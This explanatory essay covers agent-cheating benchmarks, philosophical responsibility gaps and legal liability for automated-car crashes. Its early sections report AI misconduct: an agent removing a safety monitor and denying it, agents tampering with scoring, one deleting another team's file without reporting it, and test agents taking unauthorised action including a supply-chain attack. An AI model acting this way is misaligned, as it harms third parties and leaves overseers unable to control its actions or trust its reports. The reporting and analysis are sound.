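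Even a precise rule has to be trained into the model. Anthropic does this partly through Constitutional AI, in which the model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training, as Fortune explains. The result is still a set of trained numbers, which don't contain the constitution as a list that the model must consult. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec and says it is testing new training methods. A week before the new version of the Model Spec was released, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

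### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cheat on ordinary jobs. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

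That agent gave its user the free space and left the other team worse off, much as a car might save its passenger time by passing too close to a cyclist. In the die-roll experiments on delegation, people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal, but this agent could have acted as it did even if its user didn't want any cheating.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The table shows seven of these models, and some of its figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

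| Model | Maker | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, but the test can't show that their published rules are the reason. The rates for Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so something other than the company's stated principles must account for much of the difference, perhaps the models' size or how Google trained them. Someone choosing between assistants would learn more about cheating from these figures than from the makers' documents.

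The figures have limits too. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that makers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how closely the items resemble real work. An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in two of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 8%, the same as one that cheats 8% of the time in every scenario. A user whose work resembles those two scenarios would encounter far more cheating from the first model. The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

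### Telling the model not to

Users of AI assistants, unlike car passengers, can tell the system in plain words what not to do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested such instructions with 22 models on 23 computer security tasks. An explicit list of forbidden behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. The overall drop is large enough to take seriously, but the increases are weaker evidence. The study's 1,518 runs included only one per model, task and set of instructions, so two or three extra cases among a model's 23 runs under each set could easily be chance.

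An agent's misconduct can also affect people who aren't involved in its task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 security test in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack (one made through software that other people rely on). Under a root-level rule in OpenAI's new Model Spec, which would apply in such a test, the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation.

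AISI tests models in an unusual, deliberately permissive setting, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Cyber Daily, the testers had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards less acceptable approaches. An ordinary user with the safeguards on would probably see such behaviour much less often, though the test can't show how much less.

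AISI also said it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended, needed explicit instructions against such behaviour. If specialist testers didn't foresee which prohibitions they would need, patients and office workers are unlikely to foresee them either.

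## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what a learned system does

A trained system can cause harm that neither its user nor its maker expected, and perhaps nobody deserves the blame for it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such responsibility gaps exist and, if they do, whether they matter.

### Matthias's argument

The term goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

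1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between different actions in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets that condition. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it, and the maker answers if it does something else.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
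4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack, works too fast for them, or does a job for which no expert is available.
5. So some of these machines will cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give such machines up, so the gap will grow.

In one example, a rover on Mars stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and learns which terrain is easy. It could drive into a hole without the operator steering it there, and the programmer could say that the learning method was sound and that the rover took the misleading pictures on Mars. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

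Of these examples, the robot dog is the most like a car and the weakest evidence for a gap in responsibility. Someone gave it the goal of saving power and sold it for use in flats where children live. That person couldn't have predicted this collision, but had good reason to wonder how fast the dog might learn to run.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, summarises it as a process of elimination. The programmers can't fully predict the weapon, the commander's orders don't fully determine what it attacks, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer, which leaves nobody to hold responsible. But the argument fails if the programmers or the commander deserve even part of the blame.

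### How much a maker has to foresee

In a footnote, Matthias rejects the reply that makers can predict their machines' behavior statistically. He argues that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't make a mistake. That is true, but people are often responsible for risks even when they don't know who will get hurt.

Suppose a maker's tests suggest that its cars will hit one in every 100,000 cyclists they pass, and the fleet passes a million cyclists a year. The maker should expect about ten collisions a year. If collisions are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. A human driver of the same skill who passes 500 cyclists a year has a 0.5% chance of hitting one. The maker therefore has much better grounds than any driver for expecting collisions, even though it can't tell which cyclists will be hit. If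 leaving cyclists more room would have prevented half of the collisions, the people who decided against it bear some responsibility.

Unpredictability alone isn't an excuse. Nyholm points out that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device, knowing that it runs on a random process, is responsible for the harm it does.

The third premise is strongest for machines that never stop learning, such as Matthias's elevator, which adapts to the traffic in its building from week to week. Tesla, by contrast, releases its driving software in numbered versions, so its engineers can test each one before customers get it, and somebody decides to release it. Matthias accepts that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. For cars, most of the blame would belong with the decision to sell.

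Some harms would still occur that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. Nobody deserves blame for failing to foresee that a car's paint would confuse pedestrians if they had no reason to suspect it. So Matthias is right that gaps in responsibility can occur, but their size depends partly on how much testing people demand.

### Sharing the responsibility among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, agree with Matthias that it is wrong to blame users who had no real chance to prevent a crash. They call such blame a form of defamation, and consider it worse when it comes from the state. They also doubt that users could keep watch, because accidents are rare. German cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would have one about every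 97 years, and accidents would be rarer still in a safer automated car.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin still think users owe something, because everyone who travels in an automated car exposes other people to a small risk. They don't consider this blameworthy, but they think users as a group should bear the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend on mileage.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider charging only the person whose car crashed, and reject it because that person did nothing different from other users. They argue against the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view of moral luck. Nagel held that a driver who kills a child is not to blame if entirely without fault, but is greatly to blame if slightly careless, even though luck put the child in front of the car in both cases. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that no driver is entirely without fault, since anyone who takes a car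 knows it might hit somebody. If bad luck could turn even the slightest fault into serious guilt, every driver who hit a child would be seriously guilty, which even Nagel would not accept.

A shared fund pays for harm but leaves a bereaved family with nobody to blame. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody is a fitting target. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin could reply that wanting to blame someone doesn't make anyone blameworthy.

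They have more trouble with differences between users. Their case for sharing the cost assumes that all users impose much the same risk per mile, but a driver who picks Mad Max presumably endangers people more than one who picks Sloth. They also don't show that makers are innocent. They would limit makers' liability because heavy costs could stop the development of cars that save lives. That may be a good reason to have others pay, but the maker could still deserve the blame.

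### Machines under supervision

Nyholm replies that the machine doesn't act on its own. An automated car pursues goals and follows rules, but people set the goals and can stop the car or change its software. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult directing the child is responsible. There would be a real gap in responsibility if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere, or if people lost control of their machines.

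Both drivers and engineers can be supervisors in this sense. Google said it bore some responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus in 2016. After a fatal crash the same year, Tesla said its customer was always in control. Nyholm offers five questions for working out who is responsible, which the table applies to a driver using Tesla's supervised system in the United States.

| Nyholm's question | The driver | The maker |
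|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the car? | Watches the road | Collects data and issues updates |
| Who can start it, stop it or take over? | Can do all three at once | Can change how it drives, but only later |
| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | Picks one of five profiles | Decides what each profile means |
| Who is better placed to observe it? | Sees this trip | Sees patterns across many trips |
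| Who understands roughly how it works? | Knows the manual and past trips | Knows far more, though not everything |

The driver's and the maker's columns both contain answers, which counts against a responsibility gap. The driver's answers matter most for what happens on a single trip, and the maker's matter most for behavior shared by the whole fleet.

*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to Nyholm, objects that finding the people involved doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them. The reply is right that this is harder when they aren't really working together. Unlike two bank robbers, a driver and an engineer who have never met share no plan. Nyholm grants that dividing responsibility is very difficult and doesn't attempt it.

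Supervision can also exist in name only. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that a person in charge may lack the understanding, time or mental capacity to step in. Writing mainly about the military, they want training to develop users' practical judgement about systems that nobody can fully explain. For a driver, such judgement would be most useful before switching the system on and would do little in the half-second before a collision.

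### Doubts that the gap exists or matters

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that includes asking for reasons and correcting behaviour as well as blaming, and thinks people can extend parts of it to machines. Engineers can correct a car that passes cyclists too closely, but the car can't understand the correction as criticism or regret what it did. An injured cyclist may reasonably want somebody to do both.

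The parts of the practice can also fail together. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses Herbert, an invented personnel manager who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited computer system. The system is biased against Black women and gives no reasons. Herbert couldn't have known about the bias, can't explain the advice, and doesn't share the prejudice, so it would be unfair to blame Herbert in any of the usual senses. But this gap in responsibility applies only to Herbert, because whoever built or accredited the system could have checked how often it rejected Black women.

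Peter Königs asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be bad. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) give three reasons why they would be bad. People who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and angry people who can't find the right target may settle on a scapegoat. These predictions are plausible, though the paper doesn't measure any of them. Königs could add that insurance and safety rules might prevent some of the damage even when there is no one to blame.

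Simpson and Müller accept some responsibility gaps. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and society tolerates this. They argue that society can tolerate the same from learning machines if the machines reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and fail as rarely as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would then decide how much failure is acceptable, and might sincerely judge themselves blameless when the public would not. The standard also does not settle what to do when people's interests conflict, as in the braking example, where no choice minimises the risk to both the occupants and the cyclist.

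Danaher argued in 2022 that some gaps in responsibility may be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses may carry the guilt for life. Letting a machine choose could spare people that burden.

This argument is most persuasive when the reasons on each side are close to balanced and the people affected have agreed on how the machine will choose. But delegation usually moves the choice instead of removing it. In the case of the bus on the bridge, the choice passes to a programmer. And the experiments in which people cheated more after giving a machine a vague goal suggest that people would also welcome gaps in responsibility for less tragic choices, such as whether to speed when late for a meeting.

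### Four kinds of gap

Part of this disagreement arises because people use the word "responsibility" for several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. The driving examples here are invented.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody involved in a crash could have predicted or prevented it |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part to other people | A driver can't tell an injured cyclist why the car moved over |
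| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | A road authority can't say why its traffic software sends trucks past a school |
| Active responsibility | Someone who knows that preventing the harm is their job, and is able and willing to do it | An engineer reduces drivers' complaints and assumes that a colleague is looking after cyclists |

Matthias wrote about gaps in culpability, where no individual is clearly at fault. These gaps aren't new, because large organisations have long spread decisions across many people. Learning systems make them worse by behaving in ways that are hard to predict or explain. Public accountability suffers when governments buy software from outside suppliers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors in the United States who couldn't or wouldn't explain failures in the systems that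 some states used to allocate welfare benefits.

Active responsibility concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. One of the paper's examples is a technology manager who sincerely believes that the company's products benefit the public and that limiting their side effects is someone else's job. Other people know their duty but lack the training to carry it out, or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

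A remedy for one responsibility gap can leave another open. Insurance may pay the cyclist even if nobody explains the crash. Software that explains its decisions may help the driver answer the cyclist's questions, but the explanation could come too late to prevent the harm. A manager who releases a car knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour may be culpable even if no one understands the network. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about blaming developers, who have less power over whether the car is released.

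### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps through meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had defined it well enough for engineers to use. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

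The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. "System" here includes the people, roads and rules around the machine, so a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still meet the condition if it has a lane separate from theirs.

A system can get good results without meeting the tracking condition. In one example, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, a car might leave cyclists plenty of room throughout its tests only because the test roads were wide.

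The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army can fail to meet this condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both requirements.

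Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander who deliberately uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, and is to blame because of that control.

### Whose reasons the car should follow

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant. On a 50 km/h road, a driver may want to drive at 65, the state wants at most 50, and the maker wants a speed at which few drivers intervene. A car that follows any of these preferences responds to human reasons.

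As Kozlovski explains, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest ranking reasons by how directly they influence the car's behaviour. A driver's wish to steer left is very close to that behaviour, while society's interest in safety is remote. Under their sample rule, the car acts on the closest reason that doesn't conflict with a more remote one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel but doesn't slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes back control.

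The rule would let the driver cap the car's speed at 45 in the 50 zone but not at 65. Sweden would get the strict limit it wants, and drivers could still set a lower maximum. But the maker's aim of reducing interventions is also more remote than the driver's wish, so the rule might let the maker overrule the driver too. How remote a reason is therefore can't settle whether it should prevail.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should obey all the traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes unwritten conventions, but possibly not a driver's own interpretation of them. A reasonable extension would let the user choose among the remaining options and let the maker overrule the user only for safety. The law represents the interests of cyclists and pedestrians, who can't choose the car's settings, and the user takes the trip and may get the blame. A maker's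 commercial interest in fewer interventions doesn't give it comparable authority.

That still leaves cases in which the law permits several options and good reasons support each. Kozlovski mainly argues that reasons often don't determine a single best action, even for someone who has all the facts. The experts who disagreed about overtaking the cyclist may have been in this position. A planner can always calculate a winner by giving each reason a number, but the numbers may be more precise than the reasons. Kozlovski mentions two ways to settle such cases: fixing one of several acceptable definitions of "better", or having a person commit to an option. If a town decided that cars should always wait behind cyclists on a certain road, or a user chose this before setting off, at least someone could explain the choice.

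### The driver who can brake but can't set a maximum

A driver using Tesla's system in the United States must supervise the car and can brake at any moment, but can no longer set a maximum speed. This mainly weakens tracking, meaning how well the car responds to what the driver wants. On the same trip, one driver might want to go no faster than 60, while another might be happy at 75. The car should stay below 60 for the first and could go at 75 for the second. A numerical setting would let it respond to that difference, but in the Standard profile it drives the same way for both until one of them intervenes.

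Under the ranking above, a driver who wants to exceed the limit by a chosen amount has a weak complaint, because the law overrides that wish. A driver who wants ordinary lane changes and never to exceed the limit has a much stronger complaint. None of the five profiles guarantees this lawful combination, since Sloth also makes the car change lanes too cautiously. The car also fails to track the state's reasons whenever Standard takes it to 78 in a 50 zone.

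Tracing is weaker too, though it doesn't disappear. The manual makes clear that others will hold the driver responsible, but the driver can't know in advance what speed the car will choose. Tesla's engineers know much more about that, but may believe, based on the manual, that the driver is responsible. This resembles the army in which programmers and commanders each have half of what tracing requires. The driver, however, can see on the speedometer that the car is passing 60 and then 70, and so learns its speed in time to act.

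In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match both their ability and their authority to control the system. The supervising driver has the ability and authority to stop the car from speeding, and so bears some responsibility for letting it continue. The maker, not the driver, has authority over what "Standard" means. If the car swerves at a cyclist with half a second's warning, the driver has the authority to stop it but not the ability, and so isn't to blame for failing to react.

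The driver may still be responsible for having switched the system on. A drunk driver who can't react in time is to blame for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots, who should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and then can't override the system in an emergency is responsible for skipping it.

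How far this applies to a driver depends on what the driver knew. Someone who has often seen Standard exceed the limit in town, and selects it again outside a school, knowingly risks other people's safety. Someone on a first trip who assumed that "normal speed" meant a legal speed has made a much smaller mistake, but becomes more responsible with each trip on which the car speeds. Drivers answer for taking risks they knew about or should have known about, but not automatically for everything the car does afterwards.

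Pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for much of what they check, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers must not make checking impossible or unduly difficult. A maker that gives no maximum speed for a profile, and can change the profile in an overnight update, makes checking hard even for a careful driver. This reduces the driver's share of the blame and increases the maker's, but the two shares don't have to add up to a fixed total. The maker's carelessness doesn't make a driver who watches the car reach 78 and does nothing any less careless.

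## How blame and legal liability are assigned after a violation or crash

A driver and a carmaker can both deserve blame for the same crash, but people who hear about it may not divide the blame fairly. Their judgements matter because some of them will sit on juries, and because carmakers design cars with lawsuits in mind.

### When the driver and the software both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; final version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes to volunteers and asked how much each driver was to blame. In the main comparison, a human and a machine shared the car, with one driving and the other on standby to correct mistakes.

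The stories contained two kinds of failure. In a bad intervention, the main driver is on course to avoid a pedestrian, but the standby driver swerves into them. In a missed intervention, the main driver is on course to hit the pedestrian, and the standby driver does nothing.

After a bad intervention, participants blamed whoever had swerved, with no significant difference between the human and the machine. After a missed intervention, when both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows average ratings out of 100 from the second of three studies. The machine's rating combines blame for the car and for the company that made it.

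| Missed intervention | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human on standby | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Human drives, machine on standby | 48.5 | 72.8 |
| Machine drives alone | 75.6 | No human driver |

The machine makes the same mistake in the first and last rows, but participants blamed it 16 points less when a human was supposed to be watching. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they weren't excusing the machine as the weaker driver. In the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian or five, the difference in blame between human and machine disappeared, so the effect may not extend to every kind of crash.

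In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues found that participants blamed mainly the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021) that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for comparable mistakes, but those cars were driving by themselves. The two findings are consistent if people readily blame a machine that acts alone and blame it less when a human can share the fault.

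*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) suggests that makers of standby systems might design them to step in less often, because a machine gets more of the blame for wrongly intervening than for failing to intervene. Suppose a more active system would save 20 pedestrians a year but wrongly kill one, for a net saving of 19 lives. Its maker would get most of the blame for that one death, but only part of the blame for the 20 deaths that a less active system would fail to prevent.

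Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with makers for the same reason, and suggested that federal safety rules might work better than lawsuits. But ratings of short stories are weak evidence of how juries would decide, because jurors hear days of testimony about what the company knew.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. This is usually the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. Taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

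One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

A driver who supervises software is in a similar position. Whether the term fits a particular case depends on how much control the person had and whether anyone else was held responsible for what that person did not control.

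In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited one second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

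Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to cover these weaknesses. Vasquez was looking down, and police concluded that a television show was streaming on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and overseeing its safety drivers poorly, and for doing too little about the boredom of monitoring a machine. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

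Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had real control, since the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. But Uber's managers also had control, and more time to use it. They could have kept the second person in the car, left the Volvo's automatic braking on or shortened the braking delay. Uber paid money, but Vasquez was the only person convicted.

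### Two-thirds for the driver, one-third for Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was badly hurt.

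McGee settled with the victims separately, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial in August 2025. The jury still had to decide how much of the fault was McGee's, and it found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation but all of the punitive damages.

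| | Full amount | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the $59 million was for the parents' pain and suffering.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's warnings. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. The plaintiffs argued that he might not have reached for the phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road.

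The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the case against the verdict made by business groups supporting Tesla's appeal. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The brief argues that Tesla passes both. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and the brief contends that no consumer in 2019 would have expected a car to take back control from a driver who was accelerating. It adds that extra automatic braking could make cars stop for hazards that don't exist and be hit from behind.

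The argument is good on braking but weaker on the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, so Tesla's engineers didn't need hindsight to think of either feature. It is harder to say whether those features would have prevented this crash, since McGee might have reached for his phone anyway.

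The verdict isn't a good example of a moral crumple zone. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up and braking, so McGee's larger share of the blame seems fair, and the jury still held Tesla responsible for the rest. The verdict is also evidence, though from only one case, against the fear that juries would overlook the machine's role. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, the jury readily cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*.

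The result also depended on who got hurt. In most US states, an injured person who bears most of the fault collects nothing. If a jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to the maker, as in this case, a driver who suffered $10 million of harm would collect nothing in those states and $3.3 million from the maker in a few others. According to Marquette's blog post, most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. A maker may therefore pay nothing when a defect kills an inattentive customer, but millions when the same defect kills a bystander. This gives makers a legal reason to protect people outside the car, which competes with their commercial reason to favour those inside.

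### The appeal and the settlements

Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The judge refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the case as pending.

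Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. They want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. Tesla has argued that the US Constitution caps punitive damages at the amount of the compensation, which would bring the total to about $85 million.

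Few other cases reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California at about 70 mph with Autopilot on. The crash killed the car's driver and badly injured his brother. The judge had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a pattern of Tesla settling just before a jury would hear the case. A confidential settlement compensates the family, but it produces no finding about what the software did wrong, so other drivers can't learn from it.

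### Who answers while the system is driving

In the United States, a person who uses driver assistance is still the driver. The driver gets any speeding ticket, as Lambert found in Quebec under a similar rule, and injured people usually claim on the driver's insurance. Anyone seeking payment from the manufacturer must show that the car was defective or the warnings inadequate, which takes expert witnesses and often years. The Benavides jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

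Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, the person in the driving seat will be a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. A company will be responsible instead, and the regulator can fine it, order changes or suspend its authorisation. The user is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car asks. The immunity ends once the car has given them enough warning to do so. It doesn't cover people using driver assistance, because a car that needs constant supervision can't qualify as self-driving.

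Under an earlier British law, the insurer must pay an injured victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. An injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can refuse or limit payment to a policyholder who altered the software or ignored a safety-critical update.

In Germany, the owner of any car must compensate people it injures even if nobody was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the cost. For automated driving, the law doubles the usual limit on compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident. At Level 4, the law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres the car suggests when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, and the owner's insurance must also cover the supervisor's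 liability.

China may go further in moving responsibility to makers. Under a draft revision of its traffic law, which legislators first discussed on 25 August 2026, the maker or importer would be "responsible for handling the violation" when one happens while an automated driving function is on (Xinhua, *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law*, 2026). The draft applies to systems that do all the driving under set conditions, which includes Level 3. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reads the draft as moving liability to the maker at Level 3. Cars with only driver assistance would remain under the ordinary rules.

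A maker that blames something other than its software would have to prove it. 吴 (2026), in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*, adds that makers would have to prevent drivers from switching the function on outside its intended conditions. This safeguard was one of the features missing from McGee's Tesla.

The draft's rule concerns traffic violations, though some reports describe it as making carmakers liable for accidents. Zheng Fei, a legal scholar who advised the government on the draft, says in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that it doesn't fully cover compensation, product liability or criminal liability. The draft also leaves open who is responsible while control is passing between the car and the person. An expert quoted in Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) raises the case of a system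 that switches itself off moments before a crash. If responsibility depended only on whether the system was on at impact, the human would be blamed for a situation the software had created. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the maker responsible for a fixed number of seconds after the handover.

The legislature published the draft on 28 August for 30 days of comment, according to 紫牛新闻's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026). The draft needs further readings and a majority of the standing committee to become law.

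| Arrangement | Who answers for a traffic offence | Who compensates an injured cyclist | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US driver assistance | The driver | The driver's insurer, and the maker if the cyclist proves a defect | In force |
| British self-driving cars | The authorised company | The car's insurer, which can recover from the maker | Full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| German Level 4 cars | Nobody in the car; the owner and technical supervisor have their own duties | The owner's insurer | In force |
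| Chinese automated driving | The maker or importer | Compulsory insurance, with details still to come | Draft |

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union has rewritten its law on defective products for the first time since 1985. The new directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law. It covers injured people's claims against makers, not traffic fines. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

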